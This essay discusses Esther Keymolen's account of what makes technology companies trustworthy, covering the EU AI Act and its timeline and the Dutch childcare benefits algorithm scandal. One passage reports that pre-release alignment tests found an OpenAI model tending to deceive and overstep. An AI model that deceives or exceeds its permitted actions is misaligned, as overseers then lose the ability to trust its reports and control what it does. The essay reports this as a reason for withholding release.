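# Esther Keymolen on what makes AI trustworthy

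## The technology company that says it can be trusted

Esther Keymolen is a philosopher of technology and professor of digital technology regulation at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She studies what people depend on when they trust a digital system, and who must do what to deserve that trust. To trust someone is to accept that one is vulnerable to what they freely choose to do, while expecting that it will turn out well. Relying on something is less than that, since it only means counting on it to behave as predicted, without expecting it to care about one's interests.

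Most people who depend on a technology company never meet anyone who works there. They know the app and perhaps the name of the firm behind it, but little else. In *Trustworthy tech companies*, first published online in January 2023, Keymolen (2024) asks what such a firm would have to do to deserve the trust that people place in it anyway. After Cambridge Analytica (the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns), apps that leak data, and face recognition that discriminates, companies and regulators agree that something must change. But nobody has spelled out what to expect morally of a technology company, and Keymolen worries that a company can therefore claim to have its users' interests at heart with very little risk to itself.

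### Why a company is not just a large person

Keymolen starts from what she calls the standard view of trustworthiness in philosophy. On this view, a trustworthy agent gives assurances of being trustworthy, is competent in some domain, and is committed to using that competence for the people who count on it. These are her three pillars. The philosopher Karen Jones, on whom she relies most, has a tighter definition: B is trustworthy towards A in domain D if B is competent in D and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as a compelling reason to do what A counts on. For example, a dentist can be trustworthy towards a patient about teeth but not about money.

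This literature is about trust between an I and a you, but a company is what Keymolen calls a socio-technical system, a mix of people and machines inside an organisation. A human trustee (the party that is trusted) is one person who makes the promise, has the skill and forms the intention. These are divided in a company, where users deal with the software, the employees have the skill, and the goals come from the organisation, which answers to its shareholders. Each pillar therefore has to be translated separately, and Keymolen in effect assigns each to a different part of the company: the application has to provide the assurances, the staff the competence, and the company as a whole the commitment.

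### Assurances

Much of what philosophers write about trusting well is advice to the trustor, the person who trusts. Russell Hardin, for example, wants trustors to work out whether the other party has an interest in looking after their interests. A wish to continue the relationship or protect a reputation suggests that it does. A third party known to both sides can also vouch for a stranger. Keymolen accepts all this, but objects that it leaves the job of judging trustworthiness to the person with the least information.

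Jones's idea of "rich trustworthiness" puts the burden on the person being trusted. A richly trustworthy person lets others know what they can and can't count on her for, and shows that their dependence on her will affect what she does. Promises help her do this, but having already done something similar helps more. She also needs self-knowledge, because she can't tell others the limits of her skills until she has found them out herself.

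Keymolen thinks it is too much to expect users to look up the public promises of company spokespeople, so the assurance has to come through the product. Designers now aim for ease and efficiency, which evoke trust whether or not the company has earned it. An app can work beautifully and do everything it advertises while, out of its users' sight, it leaks data, manipulates them or discriminates between them. They trust it because of the part they can see. Designing for trustworthiness, rather than only for trust, would mean giving people what they need to judge whether their confidence is warranted, which will sometimes include a reason not to use the product.

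Keymolen starts with explainability, the practice of making a system's workings understandable to people. Developers already offer explanations, but she finds the usual ones badly suited to this purpose. Technical explanations are written for engineers and help make a system more robust. Moral explanations reach a wider public, but they come after the decision, as when a bank tells a customer why its software refused a loan. Keymolen wants the explanation beforehand, during the interaction itself and preferably as a conversation. It should cover why the makers built the application, what nobody should use it for, what data they tested it on, and how closely that data resembles the setting in which it now runs. It should also cover whether the user's interests line up with the company's, and whose come first when they clash.

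That last question is much harder than the others. A lending app that told customers from the start that it puts the lender's revenue first would be honest, but it would presumably lose business to a rival that kept quiet. In *Can I still trust you, my dear doll?*, Keymolen and Van der Hof (2019) had already argued similarly that toy manufacturers have no incentive to be open about some of these matters, and that marketing works best on people who do not notice it. The first pillar therefore depends on the third, because a company will volunteer this sort of information only if it already has some reason to put its users first.

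Keymolen's main example comes from the same paper, a study of internet-connected toys. Hello Barbie is a doll that holds conversations. A child presses a button and speaks, the doll sends the recording to a speech-recognition company called ToyTalk, and ToyTalk's computers return Barbie's answer almost at once. In interviews that Keymolen and Van der Hof cite, parents found the doll rather limited, so they did not see control over its language as a pressing issue. A doll this limited is predictable, but the company keeps the recordings and can use them to improve the speech recognition. Unlike an ordinary doll, Hello Barbie may therefore behave differently a year after the parents judged it in the shop.

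People therefore have to decide again and again whether to trust such a toy, and the two scholars do not expect families to do that unprompted. They suggest a warning signal before each new stage of "smartness" begins. They also want the company to have a duty to explain any new use of personal data and, if necessary, to ask for consent again. In the 2023 article, Keymolen makes the signal her model of deliberate friction. When the doll moves from stock replies to replies that fit this particular child, an alert notifies both parent and child of the new ability. Keymolen wants this interruption, which most designers would count as a defect, because otherwise nobody would notice that the doll had changed.

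It is a good idea, but it does less than her own list of questions requires. The signal would show parents what the doll can do, but not what the company wants. A doll could announce every new skill while its maker kept making money from its recordings. The software is also proprietary, so parents would have to take the maker's word that the doll announces everything. And the renewed consent would have to come from the same parents whose control over their children's data Keymolen and Van der Hof call "essentially an illusion", because few people read the terms and the only real choice is whether to use the toy.

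### Competence

Technology companies tend to describe their competence as technical, with clever people solving technical problems and making the best products. By that account, a company would be trustworthy once it used its engineering to serve its users. Keymolen finds this too narrow for firms with such a large role in society. She points to an American debate about "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who owes clients special legal duties of loyalty because the clients depend on expertise they cannot check. Supporters of the idea say that Facebook, Google and Uber are in much the same position towards the people whose data they process, because the users are vulnerable and the companies present themselves as experts and invite trust. Keymolen notes that the proposal has critics and declines to judge it. She takes from it only the premise that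 a responsible company needs more than technical skill, a premise the European Union's expert group on AI also adopted in its 2019 guidelines.

Keymolen argues that trustworthiness also requires techno-moral competence, the trained ability to see and respond to the ethical effects of the technology one builds. She models it on the virtues, which people acquire through practice. A fair person aims to be fair everywhere, but what she does depends on the situation. To decide, she uses practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to work out what is morally required in new or unusual cases that general rules do not easily cover. Keymolen mentions some candidate virtues, including moral imagination, humility and speaking truth to power, but she is more interested in how an engineer would acquire the wisdom to use them.

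It begins with seeing properly. She borrows from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch the idea that people look at a situation through their "fat, relentless ego". Even those who sincerely want to help tend to frame the problem as one they are best placed to solve. Data scientists face a version of this problem because their work presents patients and neighbourhoods to them as proxies, labels and profiles. If an organisation holds more data about poor communities than about rich ones, a fraud-detection system that uses the data will target the poor and overlook the rich, even if nobody intends it to. This is an example of mediation, the way a technology shapes how its users see the world.

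Keymolen's remedy is training that starts early. Students already know that they don't know everything, so their egos don't get in the way, and she would make attention to ethics part of their technical courses. She would base the content on Ben Green's account of data science as a political activity, which has four stages: becoming aware of real moral problems, reflecting on them, directing one's applications towards social justice, and developing working practices that make room for a plurality of values. She would also bring a privacy lawyer, an artist or a psychologist into the classroom. This could reveal that a problem never needed a data-driven solution.

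One objection is that a company's users disagree about social justice, and some might trust a workforce less for having trained in one vision of it. Green's fourth stage and Keymolen's insistence on mixed teams each partly answer this. Keymolen does not believe that even an open-minded individual can foresee everything a product will do to people. Homogeneous teams fail to address the problems of groups they do not include, and can marginalize those groups further.

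The traditional fix is user participation, in which focus groups and invented "personas" stand in for the public. Keymolen is drawn to the more radical design justice movement, whose practitioners let a community define the project and then contribute their technical skills. This is easy to picture for a tenants' association that wants a tool for reporting damp, but harder for a social network with shareholders. Keymolen does not explain how a listed company would hand over the choice of what to build.

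### Commitment

So far the responsibility rests on employees, which Keymolen thinks is unfair to them. In research she cites, AI practitioners felt partly responsible for their systems' effects on society, but said that powerful employers, and also governments, limit what they can do. Because the company sets the goals and picks the means, it needs a motive of its own.

Philosophers sort such motives into external and internal. Someone who keeps a promise to avoid a fine or to win the good opinion of others has an external motive; someone who keeps it simply because another person is counting on it has an internal one. Jones considers external motives unreliable because the reason to behave well disappears along with the fine. Keymolen agrees with her about people but is less sure about companies. A global firm is generally too distant from any one customer to be moved by that customer's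 dependence, and a personalised service doesn't prove that anyone at the company knows what is at stake for the person using it. Companies also answer first to their shareholders, so being trustworthy is easy only while shareholders and customers want the same thing.

External motives, however, suit a company well, because penalties and lost customers are costs and a company already counts its costs. That is why Keymolen looks to the law for much of the motive. She has in mind European statutes such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, which was still a proposal when she wrote. Together they define what she calls an action space, the room for choice that the law leaves to a company, and reduce the conflicts of interest within it. Jones's account supports her here, since Jones allows that removing competing considerations can make an almost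 trustworthy agent trustworthy. At least one large developer now asks for this sort of help. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "government interventions that shift incentives", although a company that asks for rules may also hope to help write them.

Complying with the law is not enough. The GDPR requires companies to keep records and carry out impact assessments, and a company can come to treat the completed paperwork as its whole duty. It can repeatedly ask for consent without protecting the data effectively. Technology also changes faster than the law. Keymolen gives modest examples of how a company can go further. Terms and conditions are compulsory, but a company can choose to write them so that customers can understand them. A privacy policy can meet every legal requirement and still let the company store or share data in ways that users would feel are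 against their interests. A committed company would address that instead of using the law as an excuse.

Companies have also produced many ethical principles and codes of conduct of their own. Keymolen is willing to see these as a sign of internal motivation, but warns of ethics washing, which means publicising commitments that don't change what the organisation does. If a company adopts ethics as marketing, its motive is again external and will fade when the marketing advantage does. She wants voluntary codes to be enforced inside the organisation, for example through reporting requirements and audits of the reports. In a count she cites, only ten of more than 160 AI ethics guidelines had proper enforcement mechanisms.

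The figures come from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. In April 2020, Haas and Gießler (2020) reviewed the group's collection of guidelines on its behalf in *In the realm of paper tigers*. They found that private companies relied heavily on voluntary commitments, and that many of the documents were presented as proposals or aids to orientation, which played down their scope. One of their cases also bears on Keymolen's second pillar. Many engineers at Facebook, Google and Twitter are members of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers, yet the companies did not implement its ethical guidelines. Employing members of a body with good principles evidently does not bind a company to those principles.

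The count was nearly three years old when Keymolen's article appeared, and AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* has since become an archive of 167 entries, with no update after April 2020 and no new submissions since April 2024. It is good evidence about the first wave of AI ethics but weak evidence about companies now. Hagendorff analysed 22 of the major guidelines from that wave and similarly found that most often they had no actual impact on decisions. AlgorithmWatch accepts that a published promise has some value, because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the company to it, but it puts the burden of proof on the company. Keymolen proposes combining voluntary ethics with compulsion, through certification schemes or mandatory assessments like the one the Dutch House of Representatives endorsed in 2022.

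### Do users trust a company that behaves for fear of fines?

Suppose the law works, and a company protects its users' data only because the regulator would otherwise fine it. Its users can predict its conduct quite well, but they may seem merely to rely on it, as they would on a lock, rather than trust it.

Philosophers disagree about whether self-interest can motivate trustworthiness. Hardin, as Banu explains in a survey of the theories, thinks it is a valid motive as long as the trustee's interest includes the trustor's. Others, including Annette Baier and Jones, hold that to trust is to depend on someone's goodwill, or at least on an absence of ill will. Shemmer (2024), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, lists some related questions on which philosophers differ, such as whether the concern for the trustor has to be direct and whether the motive has to come from realising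 that somebody is trusting. Keymolen has no problem here if Hardin is right, but if Jones is right, a company that behaves well only under threat is not trustworthy.

Keymolen does not take up the objection in this form, but her text allows a reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliance is not trust where betrayal is impossible. Fines do not make betrayal impossible, because regulators miss things, new products appear before there are rules for them, and a company still makes choices inside the action space that no rule settles. So users rely on the company where the regulator can see and punish, and they have to trust it everywhere else. This fits her statement that commitment "starts but does not end with legal compliance". A company that is honest out of fear behaves like one that is honest out of concern until nobody is checking.

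The difficulty with this reply is that it makes a company's trustworthiness depend entirely on conduct that nobody polices. Keymolen has already granted that users' dependence seldom motivates a company there, and that voluntary ethics is often marketing. That leaves enforcement the company accepts voluntarily. This can be read as self-binding, since a company that submits to audits makes it harder to go back on its word later, when keeping it becomes expensive. Jones would probably not call that an internal motive, but it may be as close to one as an organisation can get, and an outside audit gives users better evidence than a chief executive's sincerity.

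Keymolen calls her account "rather demanding". A company needs all three pillars, and since organisations change, somebody has to keep checking that they are still in place. She adds that the account has not been tested empirically, and supposes that only a few technology companies would meet it in full. If nearly every company falls short, the account gives little help to a person who has to choose between two that do. The phrase "almost trustworthy" suggests degrees, but the article has no scale for them. As an empirical test, researchers could study whether families change how they use a doll when it announces new abilities, or just learn to ignore the announcements.

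The following case came more than three years after Keymolen's article, and applying her pillars to it is an extrapolation she has not made herself. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is a rather good assurance, because the company named a limit before any customer ran into it. Earlier that month it had added a caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical documentation of the preceding model, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, though Keymolen would want that in the product, where users might see it. However,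 Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a watchdog's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. The evidence on competence is also mixed. The tests revealed a tendency to deceive and to overstep before release, but Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points to the company's repeated failures to secure its models internally. Commitment is the hardest to judge. Jackson says that withdrawing a model on the eve of its developer conference was bound to hurt OpenAI, and that counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI seems to have made the decision alone, and it can change its own safety rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that it was doing, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Keymolen's third pillar requires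 some structure that would produce the same decision in a year when it hurt the company more. Jackson's proposal that governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release would be one.

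## The European Union's rules for trustworthy AI

Keymolen expects much of a technology company's motive to behave well to come from the law, so it matters what the law requires and when it takes effect. The European Union published non-binding ethics guidelines in 2019 and later turned part of their content into law in the AI Act. Keymolen welcomed the guidelines in her article on technology companies. She was more critical in her inaugural lecture at Tilburg University in April 2024, where she argued that EU rules of this kind often fail to account for what people are really like.

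### The guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, count 51 members, including lawyers, academic ethicists, campaigners and people from Airbus, Google and IBM. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both the technology and its social surroundings. Each component is "necessary but not sufficient" (quoted in The IT Law Wiki), so a lawful and robust system is not trustworthy unless it is also ethical.

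The group then set seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody can oversee the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure and accurate, and there is a fall-back plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: this includes the quality of the data as well as access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and what it can and cannot do.
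- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the makers avoid unfair bias, and involve the people concerned throughout the system's life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the benefits extend to future generations, and the makers consider other living beings.
- Accountability: it is possible to audit the system, and people can obtain redress.

To help organisations apply all this, the group wrote a list of questions, tried it out on volunteers in 2019 and published the final version in July 2020. The list is a voluntary self-assessment for developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use).

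Keymolen cites the guidelines to support her view of competence. Their definition of trustworthy AI also fits her view of commitment, because it lists lawfulness and ethics separately. But nobody enforces the self-assessment, so by her account the guidelines could only be a first step.

### What became law, and when

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law's aim as fostering trustworthy AI in Europe. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It now bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It allows high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or deciding who can have a loan, but subjects them to detailed requirements. Most other systems face few duties or none.

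*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes the high-risk requirements as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. These aims cover much of the guidelines' list but not well-being or the environment, and it is harder to write a legal test for the interests of future generations than for accuracy.

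The Act's duties take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendment.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices; duty to promote AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency rules; start of enforcement for most rules already in application | 2 August 2026 |
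| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time that existing generative systems had to start marking their output | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models all apply. The high-risk requirements, the part of the Act closest to the guidelines' seven requirements, do not apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by sixteen months, mainly because the technical standards were not ready and many national authorities were not in place.

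A company that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A lender's scoring software that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the high-risk rules for years.

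This is a problem for Keymolen's account of commitment, which relies partly on the Act to motivate companies. Until December 2027, the high-risk rules will put no such pressure on the lending company that puts its revenue before its customers, although data protection law already applies to it. In the meantime, the Commission runs a voluntary AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the key obligations early. A company that does so offers some evidence of commitment, though early compliance also brings good publicity.

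The amendment also affects her second pillar, competence. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI, a lower standard than techno-moral competence. Companies now only have to take measures that help develop that literacy, because lawmakers found the original duty burdensome, particularly for small firms.

### Four people the rules get wrong

Tilburg University's press release *Regulation of technology calls for a different view of humans* summarises Keymolen's inaugural lecture, *Technological Times: Looking out for the Human*. She argues that EU rules such as the GDPR, the AI Act and the 2019 guidelines take people into account, but often ineffectively, because they are designed for people who do not exist. She makes this case by discussing the citizen, the technology professional, the civil servant and the scientist.

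Data protection law gives citizens control over their own data, but Keymolen calls the citizen who exercises that control a fiction. People accept cookies without knowing what they have agreed to. They may also want options that nobody offers, such as settling privacy for a group rather than person by person, or not learning something their data could reveal, such as their risk of an inherited disease. Group privacy is the most interesting case because better-informed individuals would not solve it. If a company can infer a resident's habits from her neighbours' data, refusing to share her own does little to protect her.

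This criticism fits the GDPR better than the AI Act. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, and its ban on emotion recognition at work protects even an employee who has never heard of it. The Act does rely on the citizen in its transparency rules, since a label on AI-generated content only helps someone who notices and understands it.

Technology professionals have to apply words like "fair" and "dignity" to a product. Keymolen complains that they and their companies increasingly treat such legal and ethical questions as technical ones with an answer that somebody can program. To take an example that is not hers, a bank could approve the same share of loan applicants from two groups, or it could give applicants who would repay the same chance of a loan in either group. If repayment rates differ between the groups, it generally can't do both. A programmer can implement either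 rule, but she can't work out mathematically which one is fair. Keymolen thinks public discussion or a political decision is sometimes the better way to settle such questions.

One objection is that someone eventually has to program a definition of fairness, and that writing it into software at least makes the choice explicit, so others can inspect and challenge it more easily than a loan officer's hunch. Keymolen can accept this, since her concern is who decides, not the use of numbers. The AI Act makes that concern more pressing. If companies are presumed to comply with the law when they follow certain standards, the committees that write those standards may in practice decide how much bias or error is acceptable, and few citizens know these committees exist.

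Keymolen says that civil servants try hard to do the right thing, for example by checking whether an algorithm discriminates. Such checks compare groups, so a system can pass them and still fail a person whose circumstances fit none of its categories. She doubts that there is an easy technological solution for that person.

People turn to scientists for advice when everyone else is unsure, but scientists do not always have a clear answer either. They can set out scenarios, but Keymolen holds that some of the remaining questions belong in democratic politics. This applies to the guidelines too. An expert group can explain how a system affects privacy and safety, but its expertise gives it no special authority to say how much of one Europeans should give up for the other.

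### Alternatives, checks and a way out

Following the philosopher Helmuth Plessner, Keymolen sees people as creative and changeable, always shaping their lives with the help of technology and never finished doing so. She does not conclude that they need fixing, and thinks regulation should protect their changeability. She says that fitting technology to people is still essential, but the fit will never be perfect, so society also has to plan for failure with alternatives, checks and balances, and exit strategies.

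The guidelines already include part of this, asking for a fall-back plan, human oversight and accessible redress. A fall-back plan is for a system that breaks down, and redress is for someone it has harmed. Keymolen's alternatives would also serve people who don't fit the system or no longer want it, even when it works as its makers intended. They might include a staffed counter as well as an online form, or a contract that lets a hospital leave its software supplier without losing its records.

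Tilburg University's summary does not cover who would pay for this. Organisations often automate to save the cost of the counter, so having to keep it open removes part of the reason for automating. Smaller firms could make the same complaint about exit strategies that they made about AI literacy. There is also some tension with the 2023 article, where Keymolen valued legal frameworks partly for the certainty they give, because a company can plan around a fixed list of requirements more easily than around a duty to respect human unpredictability. The claim that regulation will "never be effective" unless it acknowledges this unpredictability seems too strong, since a ban on social scoring can work without any theory of human nature. The claim is more convincing for rules that depend on what people do, such as those on consent and human oversight.

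### Can anyone trust an AI system?

Some philosophers object to the guidelines on more basic grounds. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI is not the kind of thing that can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that people should stop using the phrase "trustworthy AI". *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) sets out the argument. When A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, is vulnerable to what B does, and may feel betrayed if B fails. A also has some view of B's motive, and theories of trust differ on the role of this motive. In the rational account, trust is a prediction from past behaviour, and the motive doesn't matter. The affective account requires B to have goodwill towards A, and the normative account requires B to have a commitment to the relationship for which A can hold B responsible.

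AI systems pass the rational test, but Ryan thinks it describes only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, and he could disappoint them, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. An AI system has no feelings, so it cannot feel goodwill towards anyone, and it cannot take responsibility for what it does. Ryan leaves that responsibility with the people who develop and use it. Pepijn Al also thinks that trust does not apply to AI.

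Pedeferri replies that the right answer may be "not yet", since a future AI might be conscious. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which performs limited tasks, whereas the AI Act now has a chapter on general-purpose models. But Ryan's argument depends on feeling and responsibility, and a system can take on many more tasks without gaining either.

A better reply compares AI to companies. Ryan accepts that people can trust a corporation as a whole, yet a corporation has no feelings either. If it can still be trustworthy, a lack of feelings can't be what disqualifies AI, and Ryan's argument has to rest on responsibility alone. That argument is still serious, because a court can fine a company but not its software. But it leaves room for the guidelines, in which the expert group extends trustworthiness to all the actors and processes around a system. On that reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand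 for AI whose makers and users deserve trust. Ryan could object that the label draws attention to the product, which might suit the company. Zanotti and colleagues defend the notion differently, by distinguishing trust in AI systems from trust between people.

Keymolen agrees with Ryan on what matters most in practice, that responsibility lies with people and organisations. Her commitment pillar applies to the company, not the app. But she is less strict about words than he is. She wants applications themselves to present their trustworthiness, and writes of "placing genuine trust in the smart doll", which on Ryan's view is a category mistake. Her article does not address whether a machine can be a trustee. She can perhaps leave this open, since her demands on the doll's maker would be the same either way. The sexist employer is more of a problem for her, because he is in the same position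 as the company that behaves well only because it fears fines.

### Who decides what the word means

Stamboliev and Christiaens are more interested in what the phrase "trustworthy AI" does politically than in whether it makes sense. They use the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's idea of an empty signifier, a word whose meaning stays open enough for groups that disagree to unite behind it. "Sustainability" is an example, since it attracts both people who want green growth and people who want less growth. "Trustworthy AI" similarly let lawyers, ethicists and industry sign the same document. They think this was a real achievement, so their title is less dismissive than it sounds. They object that one party gets to fill in the meaning, and that in the guidelines this party is industry.

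They support this with a close reading of the text. The expert group set out to support the development and use of AI, and hoped that trustworthiness would give European producers a competitive advantage. The group mostly treats ethics as something to apply after the innovation, and does not consider whether a system should be built at all. In its companion policy recommendations, it asks governments to help workers retrain for AI but says little about workers who might oppose being managed by it. The section on tensions covers only conflicts between ethical principles, whereas the bias against women in Amazon's hiring software involved a conflict between fairness and cheap screening. Finally, the assessment list addresses a "you" who owns data sets and allocates tasks, which can only be a manager.

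Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Laclau's theory holds that every coalition has a dominant member, so finding one is no surprise, and the evidence that it is industry has to come from the text. The self-assessment list's focus on developers is weak evidence because the list was written for them. The group wrote no equivalent for people affected by AI, which is more telling. Stamboliev and Christiaens also grant that the group had no mandate to write binding rules, and they limit their claim to the 2019 documents.

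The later law gives them mixed support. By banning nine practices, the EU decided that companies should not build or use certain systems at all, an option the guidelines had hardly discussed. In 2026 it postponed the high-risk duties, partly because of the cost to companies, but the same amendment added the ban on sexual deepfakes. Of the three futures the two philosophers describe, this looks most like the "status quo", in which ethics has some influence but less than industry. They fear "assimilation", where ethics serves only to make business look good, and recommend "contestation", where ethicists openly fight industry over what trustworthiness means.

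Keymolen shares their suspicion of self-assessment and ethics washing, and in the inaugural lecture she also wants to move some questions from experts to politics. She is more hopeful that good law can reconcile the two sides. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, distinguishes four dimensions of trustworthy AI: how users perceive the system, the network of actors around it, the role of governance, and the stories people tell about it. Ryan's objection mainly concerns the user's relation to the system, and Stamboliev and Christiaens write about the stories. Keymolen works mostly on the actors and the governance. In the 2023 article she treats the law as the outcome of democratic processes and does not ask how much companies influenced it or the guidelines that came before it. This is a gap in her account of commitment, because rules that a company helped to write may conflict very little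 with what it already wanted to do.

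## Public authorities that decide with algorithms

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities, who run the country's childcare benefits scheme, began using software to choose which parents to investigate. The software, known as the risk classification model, scored applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust its scoring from experience without a programmer's instructions. The civil servants who worked with it saw the scores but not what had produced them.

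When the model selected a family, the tax authorities suspended the benefit and asked for more evidence, but consistently refused to explain what was wrong or missing. They could label a family as fraudsters and demand large sums back at once over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that most had low incomes and that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. Some families lost their homes, and some couples divorced. The legal scholar Karen Yeung also reports several suicides and more than a thousand children taken into foster care in *The New Public Analytics as an Emerging Paradigm in Public Sector Administration* (2022). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal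 in January 2021.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. Dutch politicians had been tightening the rules on welfare fraud since the 1980s, and people wrote the policy that turned a clerical error into a crushing debt. The tax authorities also had to show that their data-driven fraud detection paid for itself, which gave them a reason to seize money whether or not an accusation was correct. A model without the nationality question would have spread the false accusations more evenly, but there would still have been many of them.

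### Citizens cannot leave

A customer who distrusts a bank can usually find another, but a parent can't choose another tax office. Yeung argues that firms, at least in competitive markets, have to worry about unhappy customers leaving. Citizens, however, have to deal with the government, which can also force them to pay.

Trust involves accepting one's vulnerability, but the parents in the benefits scandal were vulnerable whether they accepted it or not, so advice on how to trust wisely would not have helped them. What happened to them depended on whether the authority deserved trust. The outside pressures that Keymolen counts on to motivate companies are weaker for public authorities, which have no customers to lose and pay any fines or compensation with taxpayers' money.

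Yeung adds that a company can translate profit into a number for its software to maximise, whereas a public authority has many aims, which people dispute. Somebody therefore has to choose what the authority's software should maximise, and they often choose whatever saves the authority money or time. One such choice is what happens when a record is missing or wrong. In the Dutch system, the claimant had to prove the mistake and persuade an official to correct it. Yeung found the same arrangement in Australia, where an automated system sent unlawful debt notices to almost half a million people, and in Arkansas, where software for assessing disability benefits recorded a person with an amputated foot as having "no foot problems". The people who have to prove these mistakes often turned to the state because they were already in difficulty.

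### Yeung's thesis

Yeung sees these cases as part of a wider movement she calls the New Public Analytics, the spread of automation and data-driven decisions through public administration since about 2010. She considers it the successor to the New Public Management, the 1980s movement that brought markets and business methods into public services. The older movement had efficiency as its open goal, whereas the new one has no stated goal beyond better processes, which are hard to object to. Yeung thinks this is dangerous because a government can use the same tools for almost any purpose and pass off a political choice as a technical improvement.

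Yeung's examples come mainly from Britain. The designers of Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, expected people to claim online, but claimants could not appeal against a decision online. Developers who release software in short cycles of trial and error can end up making policy as they go, and a claimant may be unable to find out which version of the rules applied to her. Contractors also gain power, since they can charge more as a government comes to depend on their software. The data company Palantir charged the English health service £1 for its first four months of work on a Covid-19 database, £1 million for the next four, and then £23 million for two years. Yeung wants lawyers to work with policymakers and engineers on constitutional safeguards.

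### A wish for certainty

In her reply to Yeung in *New Public Analytics*, Keymolen (2023) agrees that such safeguards are necessary and adds two points about the people involved. She has also advised public authorities. Tilburg University lists her as an adviser on police ethics since January 2022, and from March 2023 to March 2026 she sat on a Finance Ministry committee that advised the tax, customs and benefits services on risk models and algorithms. Since May 2025 she has belonged to a think tank on AI in the judiciary.

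Yeung attributes governments' interest in algorithms to causes such as cloud computing, advances in machine learning, austerity, salesmanship by consultants and the technology's success in business. Keymolen adds a cause that lies in people themselves. Following Plessner, she holds that human beings are "artificial by nature" because they have to build their lives with tools, and she thinks the same is true of government. Algorithms appeal to both people and governments because they offer the prospect of a less uncertain future.

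If companies were simply pushing their products on governments, stricter procurement rules would remove most of the pressure. But if the demand comes from within government, officials will keep asking for predictions, including from software they build themselves.

But a wish for certainty is too general to explain why the Dutch authorities pursued it much harder over parents' paperwork than over their own mistakes. The politics of welfare fraud and the pressure to recover costs explain that better. The model also gave the tax authorities their predictions in a way that harmed the parents, who could not even find out what they had done wrong.

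Keymolen also warns that technology changes the aims people use it for and affects what a government sees. In one of her examples, residents could use an app to report damaged roads. Areas with fewer smartphone users had fewer reports, so their repairs fell behind. She also cites the benefits scandal to show that data represent some groups more accurately than others, but the scandal only partly fits this point. The tax authorities may well have had every applicant's nationality right. They were wrong to treat it as a sign of fraud, and better data would not have corrected that.

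### Modesty and boldness

Keymolen's second point is that law and oversight leave an action space in which civil servants and private contractors still make choices. An official can carry out a required check mechanically, with what she calls a check-box mentality, or in a way that serves the purpose of the law. A data scientist can define success as technical accuracy or keep watching how the system affects people. Because rules can't settle all such choices in advance, Keymolen turns again to practical wisdom and the virtues that support it. For public administration she picks two, modesty and boldness, and calls the combination "paradoxical leadership" because they seem hard to reconcile.

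A modest official starts by recognizing the limits of data. What a dataset shows depends on which data were available, which company the authority works with, and what political and commercial interests prompted the question. A modest official also expects technology to turn out differently from what its makers intended, and accepts that some problems don't need a data-driven answer. Keymolen says professionals should avoid blind trust in technology "at all costs" and listen to critics, especially citizens affected by a system, instead of following whatever the algorithm produces.

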